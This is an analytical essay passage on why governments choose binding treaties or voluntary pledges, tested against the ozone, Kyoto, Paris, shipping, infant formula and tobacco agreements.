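Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argued that making governments keep their promises would not help much, because the main problem is getting countries to join. A member that cheats can do no more harm than one that leaves, so any threat strong enough to stop members leaving will also stop them cheating. In the basic model, a treaty would attract no more members even if every government always obeyed the treaties it joined.

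A threat to punish free riders must also be credible. If the other members respond to one country's departure by polluting more, they harm themselves, and the harm grows as more members take part. Barrett found that nearly 200 countries could sustain full cooperation only when the total gain from it was small. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer threatened outsiders with trade restrictions, but the Kyoto Protocol had no similar way to deter free riders.

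Barrett's theory explains why treaties attract few members or require little of them. It is less useful for explaining why governments choose voluntary commitments, because a shallow treaty can be binding and still satisfy everyone. Unlike the electoral explanation, the theory predicts that small groups of countries will make deeper commitments than large ones regardless of when they hold elections, and that autocracies will free ride as readily as democracies.

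### When a rival might cheat

Governments may also refuse to be bound by a treaty because they can't tell whether a rival is complying. This is a particular problem in arms control and also affects talks between the United States and China on AI. Suspicion alone may not justify using a treaty's legal remedies, whereas a government can drop a voluntary commitment as soon as it has doubts.

When breaches are hard to prove, a country may prefer a pledge to a treaty because it can abandon a pledge without proof. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to the country, an unrestricted race is worth 1, and holding back while the rival cheats is worth 0. Suppose also that a treaty requires the country to hold back unless it can prove a breach, which it never can. If the rival has a 30% chance of cheating, the treaty is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. If the country notices half of all cheating in time to stop holding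 back under a pledge, the pledge is worth 2.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.25. But the rival may find a pledge easier to break. If its chance of cheating under a pledge is 40% instead, the pledge is worth only 2, less than the treaty.

American policy towards SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting nuclear weapons, shows the appeal of a conditional promise. The United States never ratified the treaty, but in 1981 the State Department said the country would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Ronald Reagan repeated the commitment in 1985 while accusing the Soviets of developing a prohibited missile, and reserved the right to respond in proportion. The Soviets denied breaking the agreement and accused the United States of violations. Lipson notes that the American promise was informal and its standing in domestic politics uncertain.

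Distrust can also lead governments to prefer a treaty. In *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, Verdier points out that informal agreements don't require the demanding steps, such as ratification, that help a government tell a reliable partner from one that plans to exploit it. American officials told Bradley and colleagues that they preferred binding agreements when they wanted the other side to take its obligations seriously. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, uses a binding agreement when a foreign government has to reimburse its expenses.

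A government would often like to bind its rival while staying free itself, but a treaty normally binds both. A government with a rival therefore has more reason to prefer a treaty when it can easily detect the rival's breaches and respond to them, and a voluntary commitment when it cannot. If this explanation is right, better monitoring should make governments more willing to accept binding rules even when industry's costs and the electoral calendar stay the same.

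### Where electoral motives overlap with the others

Caring more about the future makes a leader favour a treaty only if the treaty is better for the public. In the participation example, the pledges cut emissions more than the treaty does. If both would bring a leader the same credit and the same political damage, a leader who cares about the future at all should choose the pledges. The electoral explanation is needed only when a government chooses a pledge even though a treaty would have done more good.

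An unfriendly legislature may be the result of electoral politics. Senators also face elections, and the firms that would pay for a treaty can lobby them as well as the president. In that case, a president who avoids the Senate is responding to the early opposition described in premise 2. But senators may also object because they distrust the other country or want to protect their own powers, and we can't distinguish these reasons by counting votes.

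Putnam's main example of how closely domestic and international politics can be connected is the 1978 Bonn summit. West Germany agreed to extra government spending and tax cuts worth 1% of its national income, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to end controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments made these promises in a summit declaration rather than a treaty, yet they kept virtually all of them. Putnam argues that they did so because a powerful minority within each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding.

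The 1980 presidential election also mattered. Carter's domestic advisers opposed higher oil prices, and in 1979 he chose to raise American prices gradually, so that they would reach world levels only by October 1981. This postponed the politically damaging step until after the election, as premise 4 would predict. The nonbinding promise still had an effect despite the delay, because it helped Carter's economic officials win an argument they might otherwise have lost.

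Governments can use uncertainty and distrust as excuses for avoiding costs, and their later behaviour may show whether they did. A government that makes a pledge in order to learn should collect evidence and set a date to reconsider binding rules. One worried about cheating should become more willing to sign a treaty when its rival accepts inspections. If a government still insists on a pledge even though it has the votes for a treaty, the major countries are ready to join and breaches are easy to detect, the electoral explanation becomes much more convincing.

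## Ozone and climate agreements

Three agreements about the atmosphere took three different forms, although each asked governments to accept costs years or decades before most of the benefits.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would pay | Makers and users of a few chemicals | Producers and users of fossil fuels in developed countries | Whoever each government chose |
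| When limits or targets began | 1989 | 2008 | The 2020s |
| Form | Binding limits with trade restrictions | Binding targets without trade restrictions | Binding procedures with nonbinding targets |

An agreement's legal form does not appear to depend mainly on how soon its costs arrive. Montreal's limits began within two years of signing, while Kyoto gave governments more than ten, yet Montreal was not the weakest of the three agreements.

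### Why governments accepted binding limits on CFCs

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed in Vienna in 1985 to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Soon after, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

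The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to freeze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, and to halve them by about 1998. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years. Governments tightened the rules in 1990 and 1992, requiring developed countries to stop nearly all CFC production by 1996. Richer members also set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs.

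Staying outside the Montreal Protocol was expensive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later had to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were meeting the treaty's limits were exempt. For the others, each new member shrank the market open to their exports. The treaty would take effect only after at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early joiners ran little risk of bearing the cost alone.

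The United States also had little reason to free ride. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Making the same cuts alone would still have brought $1,373 billion in benefits. The agency counted deaths prevented as late as 2165, so few of these benefits would arrive before the next election. But a leader needed to give them a weight, w, of only 0.006 to find the protocol worthwhile, or 0.015 if the United States acted alone. These figures depend on how the agency valued lives so far in the future, but the protocol's benefits would have to be 170 times smaller to fall to the level of its cost.

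DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had argued for a decade that the science did not justify further limits. In September 1986 it endorsed an international cap. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and a lawsuit had forced the Environmental Protection Agency to consider new national rules. American firms had already lost most of their aerosol market to a 1978 ban that did not apply to many European competitors, and a treaty would hold those competitors to the same limits. It would also create a market for substitutes, which would cost several times as much as CFCs and attract few customers while CFCs were freely available. A voluntary commitment would have been worse for a company planning to invest in substitutes, because any rival could have ignored it.

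Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argued in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont supported regulation because it expected to profit. The timing suggests that the science mattered too. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, so it had none ready in 1986. It also opposed a complete phase-out until March 1988. Early that month it refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs, but it reversed itself within three weeks, after a NASA-led panel linked ozone losses to the chemicals.

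Organised interests eventually favoured a binding ozone treaty, which supports the theory that such interests shape the form of an agreement. The case also fits the free-riding explanation, since the treaty penalised non-members and the largest consumer would have gained by acting alone. The evidence on electoral horizons is mixed. Ronald Reagan's government signed during his final term, as premise 4 would predict, but the Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988, although a third of its seats were up for election that November.

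Parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers, though the treaty may not have caused all of this reduction. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found that countries' early cuts, made in the late 1980s, were consistent with governments acting in their own interest without cooperating. The later cuts in developing countries are harder to explain this way, because those countries received money to make them and faced trade restrictions if they stayed out of the treaty.

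The Kigali Amendment of 2016 shows that a binding climate agreement can win the required two-thirds of the Senate when the firms that would pay for it support it. The amendment extends the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Developed countries must cut their use by 85% by 2036. Bradley and colleagues record that President Biden sent the amendment to the Senate in 2021. Senators approved it 69 to 27 about seven weeks before the 2022 midterm elections. American manufacturers had substitutes to sell and campaigned for it, and Congress had already ordered a similar reduction by statute.

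### Kyoto's targets and the Senate

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on developed countries' average emissions of six greenhouse gases between 2008 and 2012, but set no targets for developing countries. Compared with 1990, the European Union had to cut its emissions by 8%, the United States by 7%, and Japan and Canada by 6%. New Zealand and Russia had to return to 1990 levels, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8%.

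On 25 July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It said that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that bound developed countries without setting limits for developing countries in the same period, or one that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but the Senate would have to approve any treaty.

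Battaglini and Harstad place this vote a few months after the proposal of the 7% target, which reverses the order of events. President Clinton proposed a return to 1990 levels only in October 1997. The United States accepted the 7% cut in December, after Vice President Al Gore had flown to Kyoto and told American negotiators to be more flexible. (The State Department later said that about four of the seven percentage points came from changes in how the protocol counted gases and forests, so the concession was smaller than it looked.)

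Clinton and Gore accepted terms that the Senate had already rejected, signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998 and never submitted it to the Senate for approval. This order of events makes the signature look more like a bid for credit. Battaglini and Harstad cite interviews by Hovi and colleagues with 26 American and European participants in the talks. The interviewers thought a plausible motive was to give the administration "a climate-friendly face", and a senior official said that Gore expected climate policy to win votes in 2000. This supports premise 1, although the administration sought that credit through a binding treaty rather than a voluntary pledge.

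The order of events supports the weak-treaty model less well. In that model, the greener party complies if it wins. George W. Bush's rejection of Kyoto in 2001 fits the model, and Battaglini and Harstad think a President Gore would probably not have abandoned plans to ratify, especially if the Senate had also changed hands. But Gore might not have been able to ratify the treaty, because he would still have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, where no member of either party had opposed the resolution.

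Free riding and national interest may explain the Senate's position without reference to elections. Sunstein reports an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it benefits of only $12 billion. On those figures, even a leader who gave the future its full weight would refuse. The estimate is contestable, since Clinton's economists put the cost at $7–12 billion a year, assuming extensive international trading of emission permits, and later research has generally found greater climate damage. Still, Kyoto's costs and benefits for Americans differed enough from Montreal's to suggest that they partly explain why the two treaties faced different opposition.

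### Did incumbents sign what their rivals would abandon?

Battaglini and Harstad cite the histories of five countries as support for their model. The following table adds the dates when power changed hands.

| Country | Government at Kyoto in 1997 | Ratification | Later decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Democratic | None | Republicans rejected the treaty in 2001 |
| Canada | Liberal | Liberals, 2002 | Conservatives took office in 2006 and announced withdrawal in 2011 |
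| Australia | Conservative coalition | Labor, 2007 | Remained a member |
| New Zealand | National | Labour, 2002 | National returned in 2008 and refused a second target in 2012 |
| Japan | Liberal Democratic | Liberal Democrats, 2002 | Democratic Party refused a second target in 2010 |

Canada comes closest to fitting the claim. Its Liberal prime minister, Jean Chrétien, ratified the treaty without trying to win over its opponents, and a Conservative government later withdrew. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the period the target covered, and spared Canada from buying credits that the environment minister said would cost about C$14 billion. In the model, however, the greener party also complies while it is in office. Canadian emissions were already about a quarter above 1990 levels in 2005, the Liberals' last full year in power. Most of the increase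 therefore came before the Conservatives took office, although Battaglini and Harstad blame a sharp rise in emissions on Conservative policy.

In Australia, John Howard's government negotiated an unusually lax target under the Kyoto Protocol, signed the treaty and then refused to ratify it. This resembles a conservative incumbent choosing a weak treaty and promising not to carry it out. But Howard said Australia would meet the target without ratifying, so the parties disagreed more about legal form than about emissions. Any electoral advantage from refusing had disappeared by 2007, when Howard lost to a Labor leader who had promised to ratify.

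New Zealand fits Battaglini and Harstad's account less well. They link its refusal of a second target in 2012 to National's return to office, but National had already governed for four years by then. National also kept the country in the treaty for the whole first period. New Zealand met its target for that period with the help of forestry and credits, so in 2012 it was declining a new obligation rather than abandoning an existing one.

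In Japan, the conservatives both negotiated and ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The party that refused a second target had promised deeper cuts than the conservatives, so it was hardly the less green of the two. Japanese officials objected that Kyoto covered only about a quarter of world emissions because it bound neither the United States nor China. Their objection supports the theories of participation better than the electoral model.

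Countries outside this group fit the pattern even less well. Governments changed hands many times in the European Union between 1997 and 2012, yet no member left the Kyoto Protocol. European law had turned the common target into national obligations, which made it harder to back out. The five histories show that elections can determine whether a country accepts or rejects a treaty, but they offer little evidence that the original signatories designed it to work that way.

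### Estimates of Kyoto's effect on emissions

All 36 countries that stayed in Kyoto's first period with a target complied with it, according to Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen's *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016). Nine of them emitted more than their limits and made up the difference with credits. Russia and other former communist countries complied easily because their industries had collapsed after 1990. Compliance therefore doesn't measure how much the treaty changed.

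Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, studied 40 countries between 1995 and 2007 to estimate what countries with targets would have emitted without them. Governments that already expected low emissions may have been readier to ratify, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was. To reduce this problem, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict ratification. Countries that join one treaty often join others, but joining a war-crimes court should not affect emissions directly.

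One study found that Kyoto targets reduced countries' domestic emissions by about 7%. But the targets did not reduce their carbon footprints, which also count emissions from making the goods they import. The share of those footprints that came from imports grew, so some emissions probably moved to countries without targets. The treaty may therefore have done little to reduce global emissions.

In a sample of 170 countries, Grunewald and Martínez-Zarzoso (2016) compared those with targets to similar ones without, and also estimated a reduction of about 7%. Maamoun (2019) reached a similar figure by comparing each country's emissions with a "synthetic" version built from countries without targets. Almer and Winkler (2017) used a related method on major emitters and found very little evidence of any effect. The three similar estimates make a modest domestic reduction plausible, but with all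 these methods it is hard to find good comparisons for rich industrial economies, because most of them had targets.

### How Paris separated duties from targets

The Paris Agreement legally requires each member to prepare an emissions target, submit a new one every five years, report on its progress and pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving the target. It does not require members to meet their targets. A committee reviews compliance but cannot impose penalties.

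The distinction was nearly lost on the last day of the talks. The final draft of Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" take the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while earlier drafts had said "should". American lawyers feared that the stronger word would require Senate approval, and Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not accept it. After a delay, a UN official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement. Obama then joined by executive agreement.

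This is unusually direct evidence for the legislative explanation, since the wording was changed to avoid a particular vote. But the Senate can't explain the whole agreement. China and India also opposed binding emissions targets, while the European Union and many small island states wanted them. A treaty with stronger duties might have lost several of the largest emitters, as theories of participation predict.

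The pledges have done little to change the course set by current policies. The UN Environment Programme projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries meet their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) separates near-term targets from promises about later decades.

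| Assumption | UN Environment Programme, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| They also meet submitted and binding long-term targets | Not separately given | 2.1°C |
| They meet every announced target, including net zero | Not separately given | 1.9°C |

In the second set of projections, fulfilling every promise would reduce warming by 0.8°C compared with current policies. Only 0.1°C of this comes from the targets for 2030 and 2035, and the rest depends on promises that later governments would have to carry out. We would expect this if leaders wanted credit now and preferred to leave the costs to their successors. But long-term targets also apply to many more years of emissions, and even a far-sighted government would plan larger cuts later because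 power plants and factories take time to replace.

Current pledges would reduce global emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Keeping overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible would require a 45% cut. Emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% between 1990 and 2015. Cheaper solar power and slower economic growth could explain part of this slowdown, so it doesn't measure the Paris Agreement's effect.

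### Withdrawals and the International Court of Justice

Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in November 2020, Joe Biden brought it back in February 2021, and Trump took it out again in January 2026. This sequence fits better than any of the Kyoto histories with the claim that incumbents join agreements their rivals will abandon. But parties that disagree about climate policy would produce the same sequence even if no president had used the agreement to win votes.

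The second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would raise projected warming by about 0.1°C, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). Climate Action Tracker puts the effect of removing American targets at 0.06–0.07°C. Both figures are calculated as if the United States would otherwise have met its targets, so the legal withdrawal itself may have a smaller effect.

In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiated both Kyoto and Paris. The Senate had approved that convention. A binding treaty with legislative support may therefore be little more durable than an executive agreement if a later president is determined to leave and the treaty allows it.

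The International Court of Justice has meanwhile narrowed the difference between binding procedures and nonbinding targets. At the urging of Vanuatu and other states, the UN General Assembly asked the court what international law requires governments to do about climate change. In July 2025 the court advised unanimously that members of the Paris Agreement aren't completely free to set their own targets. Each target must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and together the targets must be capable of achieving the agreement's temperature goal. Countries must also make serious efforts to meet their targets, although missing one does not by itself prove a breach.

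The court also found that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate under customary international law, which binds them through established practice rather than a particular treaty. This duty applies to countries that have left the Paris Agreement. A state that breaches it could have to stop the unlawful conduct and, if a causal link to the damage can be shown, pay reparations.

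The opinion is advisory and creates no penalty of its own, but it may make a supposedly voluntary target riskier to neglect by giving courts and campaigners a legal standard to cite. Governments could not have relied on this interpretation in 2015. If they now expect courts to find duties in nonbinding promises, premise 5 is weaker, and cautious governments may promise less.

### Shipping rules become weaker and later

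Opponents of a proposed binding agreement on shipping emissions have so far made it less demanding, but not voluntary. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved its draft Net-Zero Framework in April 2025. The framework would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. Amendments to an existing treaty on pollution from ships would make it legally binding.

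Governments were due to adopt the Net-Zero Framework in October 2025 but voted to postpone the decision for a year after the United States threatened the framework's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that when talks resumed, the European Union and some Pacific island states still supported a mandatory carbon price, while the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. The United States proposed a voluntary reward mechanism instead. *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reports that some delegations had also argued before the talks that the treaty on pollution from ships did not allow mandatory contributions.

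The meeting ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote on the framework. This was the second deferral, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), although most countries supported the main elements. Members agreed instead on an outline for a new legal text. The rules would enter into force in 2029 rather than 2027, and the first compliance period would begin in January 2030.

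The original framework had two levels of fuel targets, and ships that missed them would have had to buy "remedial units". The money would have helped developing countries reduce shipping emissions. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the new outline starts with a single set of targets that would be split into two at an unspecified date. The outline would also let companies comply by investing in emissions projects, and possibly keep the returns. A group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed that option.

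The dispute supports the theory of concentrated costs, although the shipping industry was divided over the framework. Its main international association supported a global rule, partly to avoid differing regional charges, while several large tanker companies objected. Most of the governments that resisted were oil producers. Electoral horizons explain less of the resistance, since Saudi Arabia has no national elections. Under premise 4, Trump should have been more willing to accept binding rules because he cannot stand again.

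The organisation's secretary-general defended the decision not to force a vote by saying that cooperation would be needed later to write guidelines and verify compliance. This is a practical argument for broad participation, but avoiding a vote also gave a determined minority more influence. The next talks are due in April 2027, and Tonga has already warned that the new outline only postpones the main disagreements.

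### When governments refuse to sign

At the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, which ended on 22 November 2026, the hosts proposed an "Antalya pact" as the main political statement. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Premise 1 does not easily explain the rejection, because signing such a statement usually brings publicity with few drawbacks.

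Accounts differ on who was responsible. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the European Union for threatening to walk out unless the pact mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. The article, written for a campaigning network that often supports developing countries' positions, reports that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak provisions on finance. Either way, some governments preferred no statement to a weak one. They may have feared criticism at home or cared about how the text would influence later negotiations.

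Governments still agreed on 36 agenda items, including arrangements for a fund that helps countries adapt to climate change, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries endorsed a global target for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035. Because the target was voluntary, they could proceed without the consent of other governments while the main negotiations were deadlocked. The target may be demanding, since Climate Action Tracker estimates that electrification would have to speed up sharply to reach it. But it gives no country a specific share, and most of the democratic leaders who endorsed it will face at least one election before 2035.

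## Health agreements: infant formula, tobacco and pandemics

Health allows a closer comparison than climate because members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, have adopted both voluntary and binding rules against the wishes of organised industries. Infant formula and tobacco are the most useful pair. In both disputes, the interests of a few large companies conflicted with the health of millions of people. Governments made the formula rules voluntary and the tobacco rules binding. Leaders focused on the short term should have been readier to accept binding rules on formula, because badly prepared formula can harm a baby within weeks, while cigarettes usually take decades to kill.

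### The WHO's legal options

The WHO's constitution gives the World Health Assembly, where all its members vote, three main ways to make rules.

| Form | Majority needed | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Simple | Nobody | Breast-milk substitutes code, 1981 |
| Regulations | Simple | Every member that does not reject them in time | International Health Regulations |
| Convention or agreement | Two-thirds | Only states that accept it | Tobacco convention, 2003 |

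A government that loses the vote can avoid being bound by a convention by not ratifying it, but to avoid being bound by regulations it must object before a deadline. Regulations therefore avoid the long wait for ratification, though the constitution allows them only on certain subjects, including quarantine and the advertising of "biological, pharmaceutical and similar products" in international trade.

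### How the formula code became a recommendation

In the 1970s campaigners accused formula companies of persuading mothers in poor countries to give up breastfeeding, even where families lacked clean water or could not afford enough formula. They began a boycott of Nestlé in 1977. According to Andersen's *Time* magazine report *The Battle of the Bottle*, the Swiss company made half of all formula sales in developing countries and three American firms made another fifth.

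In 1979 the WHO and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, brought together 150 representatives of governments, health organisations, formula companies and campaign groups. The companies agreed to voluntary guidelines against marketing abuses, according to EBSCO's *World Health Organization Adopts a Code on Breast-Milk Substitutes*. Campaigners, who said the companies widely broke these guidelines, pressed for an international code. In 1980 the World Health Assembly asked the WHO's director-general to write one in consultation with governments and "all other parties concerned" (WHO, 2020).

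The code asked governments to end consumer advertising of formula, free samples for mothers and company incentives for doctors. In March 1981 the three American firms said the draft's "highly specific and restrictive rules" would almost eliminate legitimate competition. The Assembly could still have adopted the code as regulations, but Multinational Monitor's *Infant Formula Manufacturers Urge Rejection of U.N. Code* (1981) quotes a State Department official as saying there was "no doubt" that the United States would vote against that.

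The WHO's Executive Board had already recommended the voluntary form. Its representative told the Assembly that a unanimous recommendation might have more moral force than regulations that some members opposed. Governments gave up the binding form partly for the sake of unanimity, and then did not get it. On 21 May 1981 they adopted the code by 118 votes to 1, with the United States against and Argentina, Japan and South Korea abstaining, according to WHO's *Assembly Resolution on a Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes* (1981). (In an earlier vote of 93 to 3, Chad and Bangladesh had joined the United States, but only to protest that the chair had cut short the debate.)

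American officials at first found the code acceptable. After months of lobbying by the firms and a grocery manufacturers' association, a government task force recommended abstaining, but days before the vote the White House ordered a vote against the code. Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary of state responsible, argued that limits on advertising raised "grave constitutional problems" at home and that the code might leave some babies without formula they needed.

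The constitutional argument is odd because a recommendation could not have obliged the United States to ban anything. It makes more sense if the administration was worried about what might follow. *The Infant Formula Controversy* (1981), a Heritage Foundation paper published a week before the vote, reported that industry and government feared the code would lead to UN limits on marketing in other areas and turn from a recommendation into policy.

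The desire for political credit does not explain Ronald Reagan's position on the infant formula code well. Supporting a voluntary code should have let him take some credit while giving up little, yet his administration voted against it. The House condemned the administration's position by 301 votes to 100, and the Senate expressed concern by 89 to 2. Those votes fit the political explanation better, because the resolutions let legislators side with mothers without regulating any company, and Congress never made the code law.

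Other countries did write the code into law, so the firms were right to take it seriously. By 2016, 135 of 194 countries had some legal measure based on the code, up from 103 in 2011, but only 39 had enacted all of its provisions, according to UNICEF's *Laws to protect breastfeeding inadequate in most countries* (2016). WHO and UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024) counted 146 countries with legal measures and, using a different scoring system, classed 33 countries' laws as substantially aligned with the code. Countries with stronger laws tend to have higher rates of breastfeeding, according to WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), although governments that pass such laws probably promote breastfeeding in other ways too.

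Sikkink (1986), in *Codes of conduct for transnational corporations*, attributed the infant formula code's success to broad agreement about the evidence, effective campaigning and an industry that was vulnerable to pressure. Nestlé agreed to apply the code in developing countries in 1984, after a seven-year boycott. The pressure to comply therefore came from customers rather than international law, and a company that sold nothing under its own name would have faced less of it.

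### How tobacco rules became binding

The WHO passed its first resolution on tobacco in 1970, but governments did not start negotiating a treaty until 1999. By then tobacco companies had lost much of their credibility. Lawsuits in the United States had forced them to release millions of internal documents, and in 2000 a WHO inquiry concluded that they had worked for years to undermine the organisation. In a 1999 report, the World Bank also countered the companies' main economic argument, finding that higher taxes were the most effective way to reduce smoking and would raise government revenue.

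Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway who became the WHO's director-general in 1998, was a determined sponsor of the negotiations. In 2001 Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco tried to offer a voluntary alternative by announcing their own international marketing standards. Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, describe the same tactic in national politics, where companies promoted voluntary agreements in place of laws. The companies also paid for research and worked with the hospitality industry to keep smoking legal in bars.

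African and South-East Asian governments wanted a complete ban on tobacco advertising, while the United States, Germany and Japan resisted one, partly on constitutional grounds. Negotiators settled on a comprehensive ban within five years, but let countries whose constitutions prevented it adopt restrictions instead. A similar exemption would have met Abrams's objection to the formula code, so the American constitution did not rule out binding rules on formula.

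The World Health Assembly adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control unanimously in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005. It was the first treaty the WHO negotiated under its power to adopt conventions.

### What the tobacco convention left optional

Although the tobacco convention is binding, many of its provisions require little. Governments must consider using taxes to reduce smoking, but neither the text nor its guidelines set a rate. Within three years, health warnings must cover at least 30% of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet. They "should" cover half, and governments may choose whether to include pictures. The convention sets no penalty for governments that do not comply.

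Hiilamo and Glantz compared the laws of 193 countries before the treaty with those in force in 2018 or 2019.

| Measure | What the convention asks | Countries before | Countries after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture warnings | Optional | 0% | 58% |
| Ban on advertising at the point of sale | Required, unless unconstitutional | 12% | 51% |
| Ban on smoking in pubs | "Effective measures" against smoke indoors | 0% | 40% |
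| Ban on tobacco sponsorship | Required, unless unconstitutional | 11% | 30% |
| Taxes of at least 75% of the price | No rate set | 13% | 20% |

The most popular measure was one the treaty left optional, and a required measure was among the least popular. Picture warnings are cheap for governments and cost companies little at once, whereas sponsorship bans take money from sports teams and festivals. Governments seem to have responded at least as much to these costs as to the wording. (The tax figure before the treaty covers only 102 countries, so the increase is approximate.)

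Each extra year since ratification was associated with 17% higher odds of having picture warnings and 13% higher odds of banning smoking in pubs. High taxes showed no such relationship. These associations may overstate the treaty's influence, because governments that were already keen to reduce smoking probably ratified early.

By 2016, the formula code had led 70% of countries to adopt some legal measure and 20% to enact the whole code. A voluntary code can therefore produce binding national law on a scale similar to the tobacco treaty's. The comparison is too rough to establish which form worked better, because the tobacco figures cover separate policies over a shorter period.

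### Who stayed out of the tobacco convention

By the end of 2019, Argentina, Cuba, Haiti, Morocco, Switzerland and the United States had signed the convention but not ratified it, and Indonesia had not signed it. Several of these countries grow tobacco or host large cigarette companies, which is consistent with premise 2. Industry supporters in Indonesia argued that joining would damage the economy. *FCTC ratification, smoking prevalence, and GDP per capita* found that smoking declined after countries ratified the convention, and that the decline was not associated with lower national income per person.

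But Brazil and China, two of the largest growers, ratified in 2005. Malawi, which depends heavily on tobacco exports, joined in 2023. A strong industry therefore made a government more likely to refuse, but did not always prevent it from joining.

The American signature is a better example of a leader seeking easy political credit. George W. Bush's health secretary signed the convention in May 2004, six months before the presidential election, and Bush never sent it to the Senate. Barack Obama did not send it either, even in his second term, when he could not run again. As with Kyoto, the need for 67 Senate votes may explain why the United States did not ratify the convention, but it does not explain why it signed.

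### Whether the convention reduced smoking

Smoking was already declining in many countries before the 2003 tobacco treaty, so a decline afterwards would not show that the treaty worked. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the decline had sped up, using records from 71 countries where people smoke more than 95% of the world's cigarettes.

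One of their methods, interrupted time series analysis, extended the trend since 1970 and tested for a break after the treaty's adoption. The other predicted each country's consumption from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. Neither detected an acceleration in the global decline. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted, but chance could explain a gap of up to 364. The analysis could therefore have missed a modest benefit.

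Countries differed widely from the global average. By 2013, adults in rich countries were each smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, and those in poor and middle-income countries over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that companies may have moved their marketing to places with weaker rules, which would make the treaty partly responsible for the increase. They also pointed to rising incomes, which made cigarettes more affordable, and to the European Union's requirement that new members adopt strict tobacco laws.

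Hiilamo and Glantz objected that the test measured change too early, ignoring the delay between ratifying a treaty and changing the law. Hoffman and colleagues had repeated their analysis using the year the treaty became binding in each country, but this check compared only the three years on either side. The objection is fair, because governments had five years to ban advertising.

Yach, Latif and Yurekli (2019), in *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users*, accepted the overall conclusion and called for more help with quitting and more use of less harmful products. Their foundation had received $80 million from Philip Morris International in each of the previous two years, so readers have reason to be wary of their call for less harmful products. Forrest, Taylor and Dossoumon (2019), who campaign for the treaty, replied in *Why Governments Must Prioritise Sustained Tobacco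 Control Investment* that it was "not a magic bullet" without money to carry it out.

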